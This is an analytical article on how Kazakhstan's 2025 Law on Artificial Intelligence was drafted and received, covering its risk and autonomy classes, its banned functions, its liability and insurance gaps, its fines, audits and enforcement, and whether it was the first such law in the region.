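# Reception and Criticism of Kazakhstan's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

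## What the law does and whether it was the first of its kind

The Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or AI Law, has 31 articles on how people may build and run artificial intelligence (AI) in the country. It bans some functions, sorts AI systems by risk and by autonomy, requires labels on AI-made imitations of real people and events, and leaves much of the detail to a ministry. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025. Officials and the Kazakh press presented it as the first law of its kind in Central Asia. Lawyers and scholars criticised its definitions, its sparse rules on who pays for damage, its penalties and the discretion it gives the state, and some of them doubted that AI needed its own statute.

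### How the law came about

In a speech on 11 December 2024, Tokayev asked for legislation to fix the principles of responsible AI use. The Institute of Parliamentarism, a research body under the Presidential Administration, starts from that speech in its comments on the draft, *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»*. Parliament still had two houses in 2025. The lower house, the Mazhilis, approved the bill in first reading on 14 May and in second reading on 24 September. The Astana Times covered the September vote in *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks*, but the headline was premature because the upper house, the Senate, had not yet debated the bill.

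The Senate considered the AI bill on 23 October, together with two companion bills, one of which added penalties for AI violations to the Code of Administrative Offences (Article 641-1). According to the transcript of the sitting, *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы* (Senate of Kazakhstan, 2025), the committee's rapporteur, Bibigul Akkozhina, proposed returning the AI bill to the Mazhilis with changes. The Mazhilis had provided only for voluntary insurance against damage from AI systems, and the committee wanted to allow compulsory insurance as well. The Mazhilis had also required owners who discover a risk to minimise the damage, and the committee wanted them to prevent it too. The final text reflects both changes. Parliament adopted the law on 29 October (Wolters Kluwer, *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*), and it took effect on 18 January 2026 (PwC, *Special edition №278*).

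### What it contains

The law's opening chapter sets out seven principles: legality, fairness and equality, transparency and explainability, accountability, the priority of human well-being, data protection, and safety. Most of the concrete duties fall on an AI system's owner, who has title to it, and its possessor, who holds and runs it. They must manage the system's risks for as long as it exists and review those risks at least once a year. They must also keep documentation, help users with problems, and let them read the user agreement beforehand. The law defines a user as a person who uses an AI system to perform a specific function or task.

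Article 17 classifies AI systems by risk and by autonomy. The risk level depends on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. Users would hardly notice the failure of a minimal-risk system. If a medium-risk system failed, they would lose efficiency or suffer moral or material harm. The failure of a high-risk system could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. Owners and possessors assign the risk level themselves, following state classification rules. The autonomy level depends on human control. A low-autonomy system only recommends, and a person always makes the choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that a person can correct or cancel, while nobody can correct or cancel those of a high-autonomy system. The two levels are independent, so a program that flags suspicious brain scans for a doctor has low autonomy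 but could rank as high-risk if a failure put patients' lives in danger. The AI Law has no rules of its own for highly autonomous systems and leaves them to other statutes.

The same article prohibits seven functions:

- manipulating people so that they cannot make informed decisions, or so that they make harmful ones;
- exploiting a person's vulnerability, for instance age or disability, to cause harm;
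- scoring people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, unless another law allows it;
- collecting or processing personal data in breach of data protection law;
- classifying people by biometric data in order to discriminate against them;
- reading a person's emotions without consent, unless another law allows it;
- creating and distributing output that other laws forbid.

The law requires anyone who distributes "synthetic results" to add a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can perceive. The term covers AI-made or AI-altered images, video, audio or text that simulate a person or events that never happened. Copyright protects a work made with AI only if a human contributed creatively to it. It can also protect a prompt that results from creative effort. Developers may train models on other people's works unless the author or rights holder has forbidden this in machine-readable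 form.

The law also provides for a national AI platform, which collects training data and offers a controlled environment where developers can build and test AI products for a limited time. The Institute of Parliamentarism had complained that the draft left the platform's reach unclear, and warned that the state might impose its requirements on everyone who uses AI, including individual ChatGPT users. The enacted text does not require private parties to register with the platform or connect to it. State bodies, except the "special state bodies", must give the platform's operator access to their data.

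### The official welcome

The new Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development (the AI ministry) writes the law's detailed rules and supervises compliance. According to *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law* in The Astana Times, the ministry told citizens on the day of the signing that they should know when AI influences a decision, could ask for an explanation of automated outcomes, and would keep full protection over their personal data. It also expected the law to attract foreign investment, help startups and confirm Kazakhstan as a "regional technology leader".

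The law's text is narrower than the ministry's summary. The draft that the Institute of Parliamentarism reviewed gave a right to information about automated processing to any natural person about whom an AI system helps make a decision. Article 7 of the final law gives this right to "the user" about whom such decisions are made. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, the law's definition of a user fits the bank more naturally than the applicant. The right to an explanation is also limited, because users must exercise it as the user agreement and other legislation prescribe, and the system's owner or possessor sets the conditions of use.

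Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who led the working group on the bill, also described it generously after the September vote. The Astana Times reported her as saying that users could refuse to interact with AI and that audits would be mandatory. The AI Law gives users that right unless a law requires them to use the system. It requires an audit only when an owner or possessor applies to have a high-risk system put on a state list of trusted systems. The Mazhilis chairman, Yerlan Koshanov, pointed to China, which had required social networks to label AI content since September, and noted that Kazakhstan's bill contained a similar requirement.

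Praise for the bill had begun with its first reading. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Sets Stage for AI Regulation with New Draft Law*, Sholpan Saimova, who heads a centre at the Institute of Parliamentarism, called the EU's AI Act a model for countries like Kazakhstan and described the bill as the opposite of a "reckless race for progress". She also praised the broad consultation, which included the national chamber of entrepreneurs, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and Yandex Qazaqstan. Her own institute's written comments on the draft were much less enthusiastic. Evgeny Pitolin, managing director of Datastar, liked the bill's restraint in reserving the stricter rules for autonomous, high-risk systems.

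Most of these people held state posts or had worked on the bill, so their welcome is better evidence of what the drafters intended than of what the law achieves. Praise also came from a more detached source, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which promotes civil society's legal rights. Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026) report in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence* that ICNL considers the Kazakh model among the most structured in the Eurasian region. They add that it is much more general and less developed than the EU's.

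### First in which region?

Sources describe the law as the first of its kind, but in different regions. The Astana Times and the government call it the first in Central Asia (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan). Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, call it the first specialised act on AI in the Eurasian Economic Union, the common market of Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. Astana Hub's blog post *AI without rules is a time bomb* extends the claim to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a looser association of former Soviet republics that includes the Union's members and several others, among them Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan.

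Kyrgyzstan belongs to all three groups, which complicates every claim that Kazakhstan's law was the first. Its parliament adopted a Digital Code that covers AI, among other subjects, on 18 June 2025 (24.kg, *President of Kyrgyzstan Sadyr Japarov signs Digital Code*). The president signed it on 31 July (Komarova, *In Kyrgyzstan, the Digital Code was adopted*), three and a half months before Tokayev signed the AI Law.

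According to ICNL's slide presentation *Цифровой кодекс*, Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code lets anyone design, develop and use AI systems without restriction, except for banned systems, systems of heightened danger, and systems that must disclose to people that they are dealing with AI. Owners judge for themselves whether a system raises the risk to life, constitutional rights, public safety, economic stability or the environment. If it does, stricter standards of openness, explainability, human control, accuracy and resilience apply. The cabinet then adopted detailed requirements that bind every owner of an AI system, public or private, according to 24.kg's *Cabinet approves requirements for safety and quality of AI systems*. Kyrgyzstan therefore enacted general, risk-based rules on AI before Kazakhstan did. The core of the two schemes is much alike, though ICNL's presentation describes no counterpart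 to Kazakhstan's copyright rules, autonomy levels or national AI platform.

Kazakhstan may still have been the first to put its rules into force. Akchabar's *The President signed the Digital Code* (2025) reported that the Kyrgyz code would take effect in six months, which suggests late January or early February 2026, a couple of weeks after the AI Law took effect.

Uzbekistan's Senate had approved AI legislation by 3 November 2025, a fortnight before Kazakhstan's AI Law was signed, as Asia-Plus reported in *Uzbekistan to penalize abuse of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). But Uzbekistan's president did not sign the legislation until 21 January 2026, three days after Kazakhstan's law took effect. The Uzbek act also differs in form. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it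 as a package of amendments that added a definition of AI and some general principles to the existing law on informatization. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a ministerial order introduced binding ethics rules in June 2026.

A Russian federal law of 24 April 2020, which the Institute of Parliamentarism itself cited, complicates the two wider claims. It set up a special regime for developing AI in Moscow and contained a legal definition of AI. Russia belongs to both the Eurasian Economic Union and the CIS, and this specialised act on AI is more than five years older than Kazakhstan's. It was an experiment in a single city, though, so the wider claims can stand if they are about general, nationwide statutes. Pitolin told The Astana Times in May 2025 that only one country had a separate AI statute so far and that Kazakhstan might be next. His version cannot stand, because Wolters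 Kluwer counts both South Korea and Japan among the countries that had national frameworks before Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan passed the first statute in Central Asia that deals only with AI and applies across the whole economy. The claim "first to regulate AI" is wrong, and "first comprehensive law" is accurate only as a description of the law's reach. It describes the content poorly, because the AI Law leaves compensation to the Civil Code, penalties to the Code of Administrative Offences and fully automated decisions to data protection law. Kazakh scholars disagree about whether it is a framework law. N.N. Turetskiy, whom Rustembekova and Zhagalov cite, says it is not and calls it an independent regulatory architecture. Rustembekova and Zhagalov respond that it mostly sets out principles and needs further legal acts to put them into effect. Their description seems better, since the law leaves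 so many questions to other laws.

### Whether AI needed its own statute

The Institute of Parliamentarism had questioned the whole design while the bill was still a draft. At the time, Kazakhstan was also writing a Digital Code as the basic act for everything digital. The institute argued that AI is part of the digital environment, so the principles that govern other digital technology should govern it too. It also denied that AI is a separate field for the law, because it saw AI as a software product that many industries use, much as they use other software. It therefore wanted the rules either inside the Digital Code or in one act with common principles for every industry, and it complained that the relation between the bill and the code remained unclear. A defender of the AI Law could reply that it is itself one act with common principles for every industry, but the complaint about its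 relation to the code is harder to answer.

Senator Andrei Lukin raised a related question on 23 October. The bill defined an AI system as an "object of informatization", a category from Kazakhstan's older information technology law, and he asked how the two laws would fit together. Dmitriy Mun, the vice-minister for AI, replied that the drafters had harmonised the terms and that there were no contradictions. Smyshlyayeva told the Senate that AI is an entirely new kind of entity, which no longer fits the notion of a technology and can exist even in biological media. She said the drafters had therefore kept the definition of AI separate from legal relations and started regulation with AI systems, which fit into the existing rules for the technology market.

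This is a reason to define AI separately, but a much weaker reason to pass a separate statute. If regulation starts with systems, and information technology law ordinarily covers systems, the rules could have gone into that law too.

Timing probably mattered more, because a separate statute gave the government AI rules sooner. Tokayev said in October 2025 that the Digital Code "cannot be adopted in a rush", according to Tengrinews's *Kazakhstan signs Digital Code*. He signed it in January 2026, and it entered into force on 12 July, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, almost six months after the AI Law. Because the code also covers AI, the separate statute caused some of the problems that the institute had feared. *Digital Compliance 2026*, by the law firm GRATA International, found "systemic inconsistencies" in the new body of rules formed by the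 AI Law, the code and the amended personal data law.

Nurmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, wanted parliament to start with targeted amendments to existing legislation, for example on compulsory insurance and consumer protection, and to write a dedicated AI law later, focused on high-risk systems. They argued that AI has too many uses, and research on it is too thin, for a comprehensive set of directly binding rules, which would be hard to apply and "most likely, even harmful". They also argued that legislators cannot foresee all the risks. They read the government's own AI strategy for 2024–2029 as treating light regulation as a technological advantage.

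Nurmagambetov and colleagues object to a state classifier that would prohibit any AI system with capabilities outside its list, but the enacted law bans only the seven functions. Their article appeared on 4 December 2025, but they had submitted it in August, so they were probably describing an earlier draft. Their warning against regulating in ignorance is also somewhat less persuasive because the law leaves so much to be decided later. Pitolin had argued the opposite in May, saying that one clear legal framework would speed up the use of AI in industries such as construction and oil, where digitalisation had stalled, and that a lack of oversight led to distrust and security risks. Neither side offered evidence from Kazakhstan on how companies respond to either approach.

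In practice Kazakhstan is taking the two steps in reverse order, with the general law first and the sectoral rules after it. On 25 November 2026 a bill on safety requirements for AI in medicine passed its first reading in the Kurultai, as the country's parliament is now called. Under the bill, doctors would remain responsible for diagnoses and treatment. By then more than 700 healthcare facilities were using AI applications, according to health ministry figures in The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation*.

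## Unclear definitions and uncertain liability

Under the medical bill, the doctor is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The AI Law does not assign responsibility as clearly in other fields, and critics attribute much of the uncertainty to its definitions. However, several critics were writing about the 28-article draft of early 2025, and parliament rewrote some of the disputed terms before passing the law.

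### What counts as artificial intelligence

The first draft defined AI as an information and communication technology that "imitates or exceeds human cognitive functions" to perform intellectual tasks and find solutions (English wording from Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*). The Institute of Parliamentarism argued that the law should instead define AI as a set of technologies, much as Russia's Moscow law does, because AI is a collection of methods, including machine learning, computer vision and language processing. In *Overview Of Kazakhstani Draft Laws On Artificial Intelligence*, a GRATA International article, Akhmetova (2025) called the draft's definitions "overly general and vague" and preferred the EU's definition, which names characteristics such as autonomy, adaptability and the ability to draw conclusions.

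*The law of the Republic of Kazakhstan «On artificial intelligence»* (2025), by Salimgerei, Duysenov and colleagues at Al-Farabi Kazakh National University, objects to the word "exceeds" in an earlier definition of AI. It grants that machines finish tasks far faster than people but denies that speed makes them superior in cognition, citing the philosopher John Searle, for whom a mind grasps meanings while a program only handles symbols. The article sets out to analyse the bill that the Mazhilis adopted on 24 September 2025, but it quotes the older definition. The adopted bill already contained the law's current definition of AI as a "functional ability" to imitate human cognitive functions, with results that match or surpass those of human intellectual activity. The law therefore no longer ranks AI above human cognition but compares only results, which is much easier to defend.

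Parliament thus dropped the word "technology" instead of making it plural. Smyshlyayeva argued in the Senate that AI has become more than a technology and could exist in biological media. Her argument can be read as a reply to the institute, but it is a strange one because the law regulates only software.

The wording of the definition of AI matters less than the critics supposed. The first draft defined an AI system as an object of informatization that works on the basis of AI, so the law's scope depended on the meaning of AI. The enacted AI Law instead defines a system by the AI models it runs on. A model is a software product that performs specialised tasks and can adapt to changing conditions, learn from experience and optimise its work. This supports Smyshlyayeva's statement that regulation starts with AI systems. Khamidullina and Greshnikov overstate the role of the definition of AI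 when they think it serves to separate AI systems from other digital products.

The vague term is now "model". Many programs stop learning after release, and a bank may keep the same scoring formula for years. Whether such a program is "capable of" learning is debatable, and a general-purpose chatbot hardly performs "specialised tasks". Article 13 lets the AI ministry settle these cases by approving the criteria for which products count as AI systems. Akhmetova had warned that leaving so much detail to the ministry invites arbitrary decisions, and her warning applies here at least as much as it did to the draft.

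The institute got one of the changes it sought. The draft defined generative AI separately, and the definition included the "alteration of reality". The institute asked whether this meant changing physical objects or making digital models that people take for real. Parliament deleted the definition and tied labelling to imitations of people and events.

### Owners, possessors and the missing developer

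The institute also objected that the draft gave owners and possessors the same rights and duties. It could not tell whether a possessor may modify an AI system or lease it to someone else. It asked parliament to separate the two terms or delete one. Parliament did neither. The enacted law defines 15 terms but not these two, and Article 15 still gives both the same list of rights and duties.

This overlap would do little harm with a physical machine, and it might even help a victim, who could turn to either party. Responsibility is harder to assign for software. If a Kazakh company pays for access to a model on a foreign supplier's servers, the supplier both owns and possesses the model, while the company only sends it requests. The company may then be only a user, and the foreign supplier would have the duties to manage risks and keep documentation. The institute had foreseen this problem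 and proposed that whoever uses, deploys or distributes a foreign system in Kazakhstan should be responsible for the legality of its output if that output significantly affects Kazakh users. The enacted text makes owners and possessors responsible for the output and has no special rule for foreign systems.

In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov of the law firm AEQUITAS pointed out that the enacted law does not define "developer", "distributor" or "integrator" (a firm that builds someone else's AI into a client's systems). They argue that this makes it hard to divide responsibility among a supplier such as OpenAI, a local IT company and the Kazakh owner. The EU's act names all of its main parties, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors, as Akhmetova had noted when discussing the draft of the Kazakh law.

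Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating or operating an AI system responsible according to their role, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov accept that this includes developers. However, the law does not list what a developer must do. A buyer has to document a system and manage its risks, even if only the developer knows what went into its training. The AI Law does not expressly require the developer to share that knowledge, so buyers will have to secure it by contract. Khamidullina and Greshnikov would make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for defects in a system's architecture.

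### Who is a user?

By its September vote, the Mazhilis had given the right to be informed to "the user" instead of every affected individual, and had narrowed the definition of "user". The first draft defined a user as anyone who uses an AI system or the results of its work, but the September text omitted the results. No senator raised either change on 23 October.

Article 7 now refers to a user about whom decisions are made, so the term "user" must include some people who are themselves judged. A person who applies for a loan in a bank's app arguably uses the bank's system for a task, namely getting a loan. That reading hardly works for someone whose paper form a clerk types into the same system, or for a job applicant whose CV an employer screens. It would be odd for a legal right to depend on who enters the data, so a court might read "user" broadly to avoid that result.

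A broad reading also has a drawback, because Article 8 requires users, along with owners and possessors, to keep the system under continuous control. Akhmetova criticised this duty in the draft, arguing that ordinary people often lack the knowledge to control an AI system and might be held responsible for consequences they could not prevent. The institute similarly observed that ordinary users can adjust only the settings open to them. The enacted version limits the duty to what each party's role allows but still applies it to users.

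The personal data law more directly protects people judged by systems that others operate. A companion law signed on the same day, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), added Article 19-1 to the personal data law. The article protects the "subject", which the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013) defines as the individual to whom the data refer. A loan applicant is therefore a subject no matter who operates the system.

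Article 19-1 prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights or legitimate interests, unless the person consents or another law allows it. Whoever handles the data must explain the procedure and its possible consequences and let the person object. They must consider an objection within three working days and report the outcome, and the person may appeal. The institute had complained that the draft AI law set no deadline or procedure for objections, and the companion law partly addresses this. However, it does not require a human to make the decision again, and a bank can ask for consent on the application form.

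The companion law's definition of automated processing leaves a larger gap because it covers only processing in which the data's owner, the operator and third parties take no part. If a loan officer signs off on a program's refusal of a loan, the bank can argue that Article 19-1 does not apply. Article 7 of the AI Law, by contrast, covers any decision made "using" AI, including one that a person signs, but protects only users. A non-user may therefore have no protection under either provision if an official decides their case on an AI system's advice.

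This situation is likely common in the public sector. Mun, the vice-minister for AI, told senators that tax authorities had used algorithms for seven or eight years to pick out cases for officials to recheck, and that no state system makes decisions without a person's signature. He presented the signature as a safeguard, but it may also put the decision outside the scope of Article 19-1.

Parliament has since amended the personal data law again. According to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026), a new definition in force since 11 July 2026 may cover pieces of information that did not previously count as personal data on their own. That could matter for scoring systems, which combine many small details about a person. Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026) reports further amendments, most of which were due to take effect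 on 25 August.

### A risk level based on breakdowns

The first draft already based the risk level on what would happen if a system broke down or stopped, and parliament's main change to this test was to add moral harm to the medium level. The test suits a program that controls a power grid much better than one that does harm while it is working.

A bank could buy a credit-scoring system that marks down everyone from certain rural districts, whatever their repayment record. The system never crashes and works exactly as its developer designed it. Its output is unlawful because Article 6 forbids discrimination by place of residence. Its risk level, however, depends on what would happen if it stopped. Loan officers would have to assess applications by hand, which would be slower and might cost the bank money, so the system is medium-risk. At a very large bank, a long outage might hurt the economy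 enough to make it high-risk. Neither classification considers the harm to rejected applicants, who would be better off if the system stopped. The EU's act, by contrast, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Biased output might itself count as a "disruption" of the system's functioning if a programming error caused the bias, but calling it one stretches the word's meaning when the system does what its developer intended.

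The autonomy level does not make up for the omission, because it measures human control, not harm. A lending system has low autonomy if it only advises a loan officer who makes every decision. It has medium autonomy if it rejects applicants itself and staff can reverse the rejection. In discussing recommender systems, GRATA International adds that the human in this test must be someone on the owner's side. The applicant's freedom to try another bank therefore does not lower the level.

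The risk test is flawed, but fewer duties depend on the risk level than one might expect. Every owner and possessor of a system, whatever its risk level, must identify and reduce the risks it poses in its intended use, including discrimination. The amount of documentation depends on the system's effect on people's rights, freedoms and interests, which is a better measure. Salimgerei and colleagues complain that the law gives no criteria for assessing risks and no procedure for checking the assessment. They are largely right about the AI Law itself, since Article 18 lists the steps of risk management but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

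Credit scoring also closely resembles the banned scoring of people on their behaviour or personal traits, a problem that the bank's risk level does not show. A careful bank would want to know which other law permits credit scoring.

### Who would compensate the applicant?

A rejected applicant who wants compensation has to rely on other laws. Article 8 makes everyone involved responsible "as established by the laws" of Kazakhstan, and Article 24 refers claims for damage to the Civil Code. The institute had complained that Article 8 of the draft did not say whether the developer, the operator or the user is responsible for a mistake, and it warned of a legal vacuum. Parliament responded mainly by adding the reference to other laws. Salimgerei and colleagues object that Article 15 sets no liability for harm. Articles 8 and 24 address this objection only partly, because they refer to other laws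 instead of setting out liability themselves.

According to Khamidullina and Greshnikov, the Civil Code has no special rules on damage caused by autonomous AI, so courts will probably apply the general rules on torts (wrongs for which victims can claim compensation) by analogy. The claimant would then have to prove an unlawful act, fault, and a direct causal link to the damage. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it "virtually impossible" to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when the harm comes from multi-layered machine learning.

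This is plausible for the programmer but seems too pessimistic for the bank. By the paper's own account, an owner may be at fault for choosing a consumer chatbot to score borrowers, failing to check a system for bias against its own clients, or refusing human oversight. An applicant can prove such failures without knowing how the model reached its result. The unlawful act is also easier to establish than before, since Article 6 expressly forbids discrimination by AI systems and Article 21 makes owners and possessors responsible for ensuring that output is lawful.

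Causation is probably harder to prove. The bank can argue that it would have refused the loan anyway because of the applicant's income or debts, and it holds the records that would show whether this is true. Article 16 lets users ask what data a decision was based on, but only as far as the user agreement and commercial secrecy allow, and the applicant may not count as a user. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the court expected the applicant to prove the bank's fault or the bank to disprove it. A claim under the personal data law may be more promising because, as Khamidullina and Greshnikov note, Kazakh courts have a well-developed practice on data breaches and often hold companies liable.

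The supplier could also be liable if it trained the model badly or left out necessary safeguards. Khamidullina and Greshnikov use a similar case of a refused loan, and they would divide liability between lender and supplier according to whether the training was appropriate, whether the lender could check the system, and whether the lender supervised it properly. The contract between lender and supplier can decide who finally bears the cost, but the applicant is not a party to it and should not lose a claim because of its terms.

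Even if a court counts the applicant as a user, they face little risk of liability. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect users to be liable only for intentional unlawful acts, and being scored is not such an act.

In the Senate debate, Senator Sovetbek Medebayev mentioned a Yandex robot that had blocked a government motorcade and asked who is responsible when AI in a machine causes an incident. Mun spoke mainly of people who build or use AI with bad intentions, whom the criminal and administrative codes would cover. He conceded that the bill did not yet provide for such cases and promised amendments. His answer did not address accidents.

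Smyshlyayeva gave a fuller answer, saying that highly autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles, would need separate laws. The first draft had banned fully autonomous systems, so parliament had loosened the rules on this point. For ordinary systems, she said liability would be shared between the developer and the person who possesses and runs the system, in proportions that depend on their contracts, "like any product". This rule is workable between companies, but it offers little guidance to an outsider who has been harmed, and the law does not define "developer".

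Senator Ali Bektayev said it was hard to establish cause and effect in law when a person followed an AI system's wrong recommendation and suffered harm. He also said that voluntary insurance left victims unprotected, and that neither the standards for insurance contracts nor the levels of risk were fully settled. He still supported the bill, and nobody replied to his concerns before the chairman moved to the vote.

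### Insurance

Insurance could spare victims some of this trouble, because an insurer can pay even when the company that caused the harm cannot. Senator Bekbol Orynbasarov asked how the state would insure itself against errors by its own AI systems, which could lose the state money and public trust. Mun replied that the ministry reviews the technical specifications of state systems and ensures that a person makes the final decision. These measures may prevent some errors, but they do not provide compensation for those that still occur.

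Mun defended voluntary insurance for the wider market. He thought it was too early to require insurance for medium-risk systems because the ministry first had to study the market and the possible consequences. The ministry was already working on a later version of the law that might make insurance compulsory for high-risk systems. The Senate's amendment on compulsory insurance does not itself require insurance, because Article 24 leaves the matter to other laws. In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov were still advising companies to insure voluntarily.

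The risk test could leave rejected applicants worse off. If insurance becomes compulsory only for high-risk systems, as Mun suggested, a bank will not have to insure a medium-risk scoring system, however many people the system wrongly rejects.

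## Enforcement and the cost to business

An applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's scoring system may struggle to win compensation. The state could still punish the bank, but its means of doing so are modest. Under the AI Law, the bank rates the risk of its own system, and no official has to approve the rating or the system before the bank starts using it. The AI ministry supervises compliance afterwards, and Article 641-1 of the Code of Administrative Offences sets the fines.

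### What Article 641-1 punishes

The article contains two offences, which the consulting firm EY summarises in its overview of the law. Owners and possessors commit a labelling offence if they fail to tell users about synthetic results that may mislead them. They commit a risk-management offence if they fail to manage the risks of a high-risk system and harm follows. This harm includes damage to people's health or well-being, discrimination, human rights violations and the spread of prohibited or false information. The article does not cover conduct that amounts to a crime.

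The fines depend on the size of the business and rise for a repeat offence within a year. Ulitin, in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the amounts for 2026:

| Offender | First offence (tenge) | Repeat offence (tenge) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 64,875 | 129,750 |
| Small business or non-profit | 86,500 | 216,250 |
| Medium-sized business | 129,750 | 302,750 |
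| Large business | 432,500 | 865,000 |

The highest of these fines is worth less than $2,000.

Ulitin writes that "owners or users" are liable, while EY names only owners and possessors. EY's version is probably right, because the draft article that the Institute of Parliamentarism quoted also named only those two groups. If so, a person who makes a deepfake with someone else's app and posts it without a label breaks Article 21 of the AI Law but does not commit the labelling offence.

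The draft article covered AI systems at every risk level, whereas the offence in EY's summary covers only high-risk ones. If the bank correctly rates its scoring system as medium-risk, it therefore does not commit the risk-management offence even when the system discriminates against rural applicants, although discrimination is one of the harms listed in the offence. A bank that rates a high-risk system too low might also avoid liability for a while. The ministry could presumably dispute a rating that breaks the state classification rules, but the AI Law sets out no procedure for this.

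Article 641-1 sets no penalty for breaching some duties. Neither offence covers missing documentation, a skipped annual risk review that harmed nobody, or merely operating a system with a banned function. Other laws may punish some of this conduct, such as the unlawful processing of personal data.

### When an audit is compulsory

An independent audit could catch what owners miss or conceal, but Article 19 requires one only for a place on the state lists of trusted high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems* has a misleading headline, because the rules the article describes concern applications for these lists. *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, from the international intellectual property association AIPPI, calls the lists voluntary. To apply, the owner submits proof of intellectual property rights and a favourable audit report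 to the state agency for its industry. The agency has ten working days to review the documents and five more to publish successful entries.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov read the AI Law as also requiring an audit of high-risk systems that belong to critical information and communications infrastructure. The closest provision is in Article 17, which does not mention audits. It treats such systems, and systems that create state electronic information resources, as state systems for the purposes of information security. Their owners may therefore have to put them through security tests, and perhaps a security audit, but only if the information security rules require it.

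A security audit would also cover less than the audit for the trusted lists. According to EY, private auditors carry out the trusted-list audit under 2018 rules for information systems. Article 20 of the AI Law adds checks on whether the training data are of good quality and lawfully used, and whether the system has any banned functions. No other provision of the law requires an outsider to look for those functions. However, an owner who expects to fail these checks has little reason to apply, since the law offers no reward for a listing except public trust. The lists could still become important if large customers or state buyers refused to use unlisted systems.

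### Can the ministry enforce the law?

The AI ministry both supervises AI and supports its development, and these roles may conflict. Article 13 puts it in charge of policy, rules, control and supervision, while Article 28 makes it one of the bodies that support AI development. It also decides who gets priority access to the national AI platform's computing resources. In the Senate debate of October 2025, vice-minister Mun said that "we" had created more than ten AI assistants with various state bodies, and that the assistants' answers were 80 to 85% accurate. The ministry may therefore have to supervise systems it helped to build.

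Making one ministry responsible for both promoting AI and deciding when to punish those who use it is defensible in a country with few AI specialists, since a second body would have to compete for the same people. But it gives the same officials two jobs that may conflict. There is no evidence so far that they have been lenient or strict. No fines, inspections or court cases under Article 641-1 have been reported since January 2026, although small administrative fines seldom make the news. In June, Khamidullina and Greshnikov implied that court practice on AI was still undeveloped.

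Specialists are scarce. Senator Suindik Aldashev described an acute shortage of engineers, programmers and data analysts, and the committee's rapporteur counted 479 scientists doing AI research nationwide. The Times of Central Asia reports a similar shortage in finance, where some market participants privately fear that supervisors will develop blind spots as models grow more complex. None of these sources gives figures for the ministry's own staff. But to show that a bank managed its risks badly, a supervisor needs people who can examine a model, and it must compete with banks to hire them.

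More staff would not solve the problem of enforcing the law against foreign services. The Institute of Parliamentarism pointed out that people in Kazakhstan can freely use foreign platforms, whose algorithms may not comply with Kazakh law, while a national law binds only those within the country's jurisdiction. It concluded that foreign systems would remain outside Kazakhstan's legal control. This is somewhat overstated, because the ministry can still act against a local company that owns or holds a foreign-made system. But it would have trouble collecting a fine from a supplier with no local presence, and 865,000 tenge would be negligible to a large supplier.

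Deepfakes are hard to police even when everyone involved is in Kazakhstan. Senator Serik Shaidarov told the Senate that even specialists struggle to recognise them and that fraudsters imitate relatives on video calls to ask for money. Mun mainly cited the labelling rule and plans to detect fraudulent calls, until the Senate's chairman reminded him that the question also concerned social networks. Smyshlyayeva acknowledged that many deepfakes are so good that existing systems rarely detect them unless the victim complains. She said this is why most countries punish fraud or disinformation committed with a deepfake rather than the creation of the deepfake itself.

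Her explanation also shows the limits of the labelling offence, since a fraudster will not label a fake voice and the rule mainly binds companies that were willing to follow it anyway. Labels can still help viewers recognise harmless imitations. To deal with fraudsters, Smyshlyayeva had proposed amending the Criminal Code, which already treats the use of an "information system" as an aggravating circumstance in fraud. She wanted to replace this term with the broader "object of informatization", which would cover AI systems.

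The institute worried instead that the state might punish an owner twice for the same content. Article 456-2 of the Code of Administrative Offences already penalises spreading false information. If a chatbot generates a false news story, its owner might be liable under that article for spreading it and under Article 641-1 for failing to control the chatbot. The institute proposed a note to Article 641-1 under which Article 456-2 would apply whenever a user, operator or other person had initiated the publication.

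The institute's own advice would have increased this overlap. The draft of Article 641-1 referred to "prohibited" information, and the institute wanted to change this to "false" information, which Article 456-2 covers. According to EY's summary, the enacted offence covers both prohibited and false information. Neither EY nor Ulitin mentions the note the institute proposed. Double punishment still seems unlikely, because the risk-management offence applies only to high-risk systems and few chatbots would cause an emergency if they failed.

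### What compliance costs

Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider the fines insignificant for medium-sized and large businesses. A small business would pay less than $200 for a first offence. Compliance probably costs more, since a company has to classify its AI systems, document them, manage their risks and support their users. Amendments to consumer law also require sellers to explain the risks and safe use of products with AI components, for example on the packaging. The new data protection rules forbid companies from building databases by indiscriminately collecting personal data from public sources. Companies that send users' data to foreign cloud services must check that they have proper consent.

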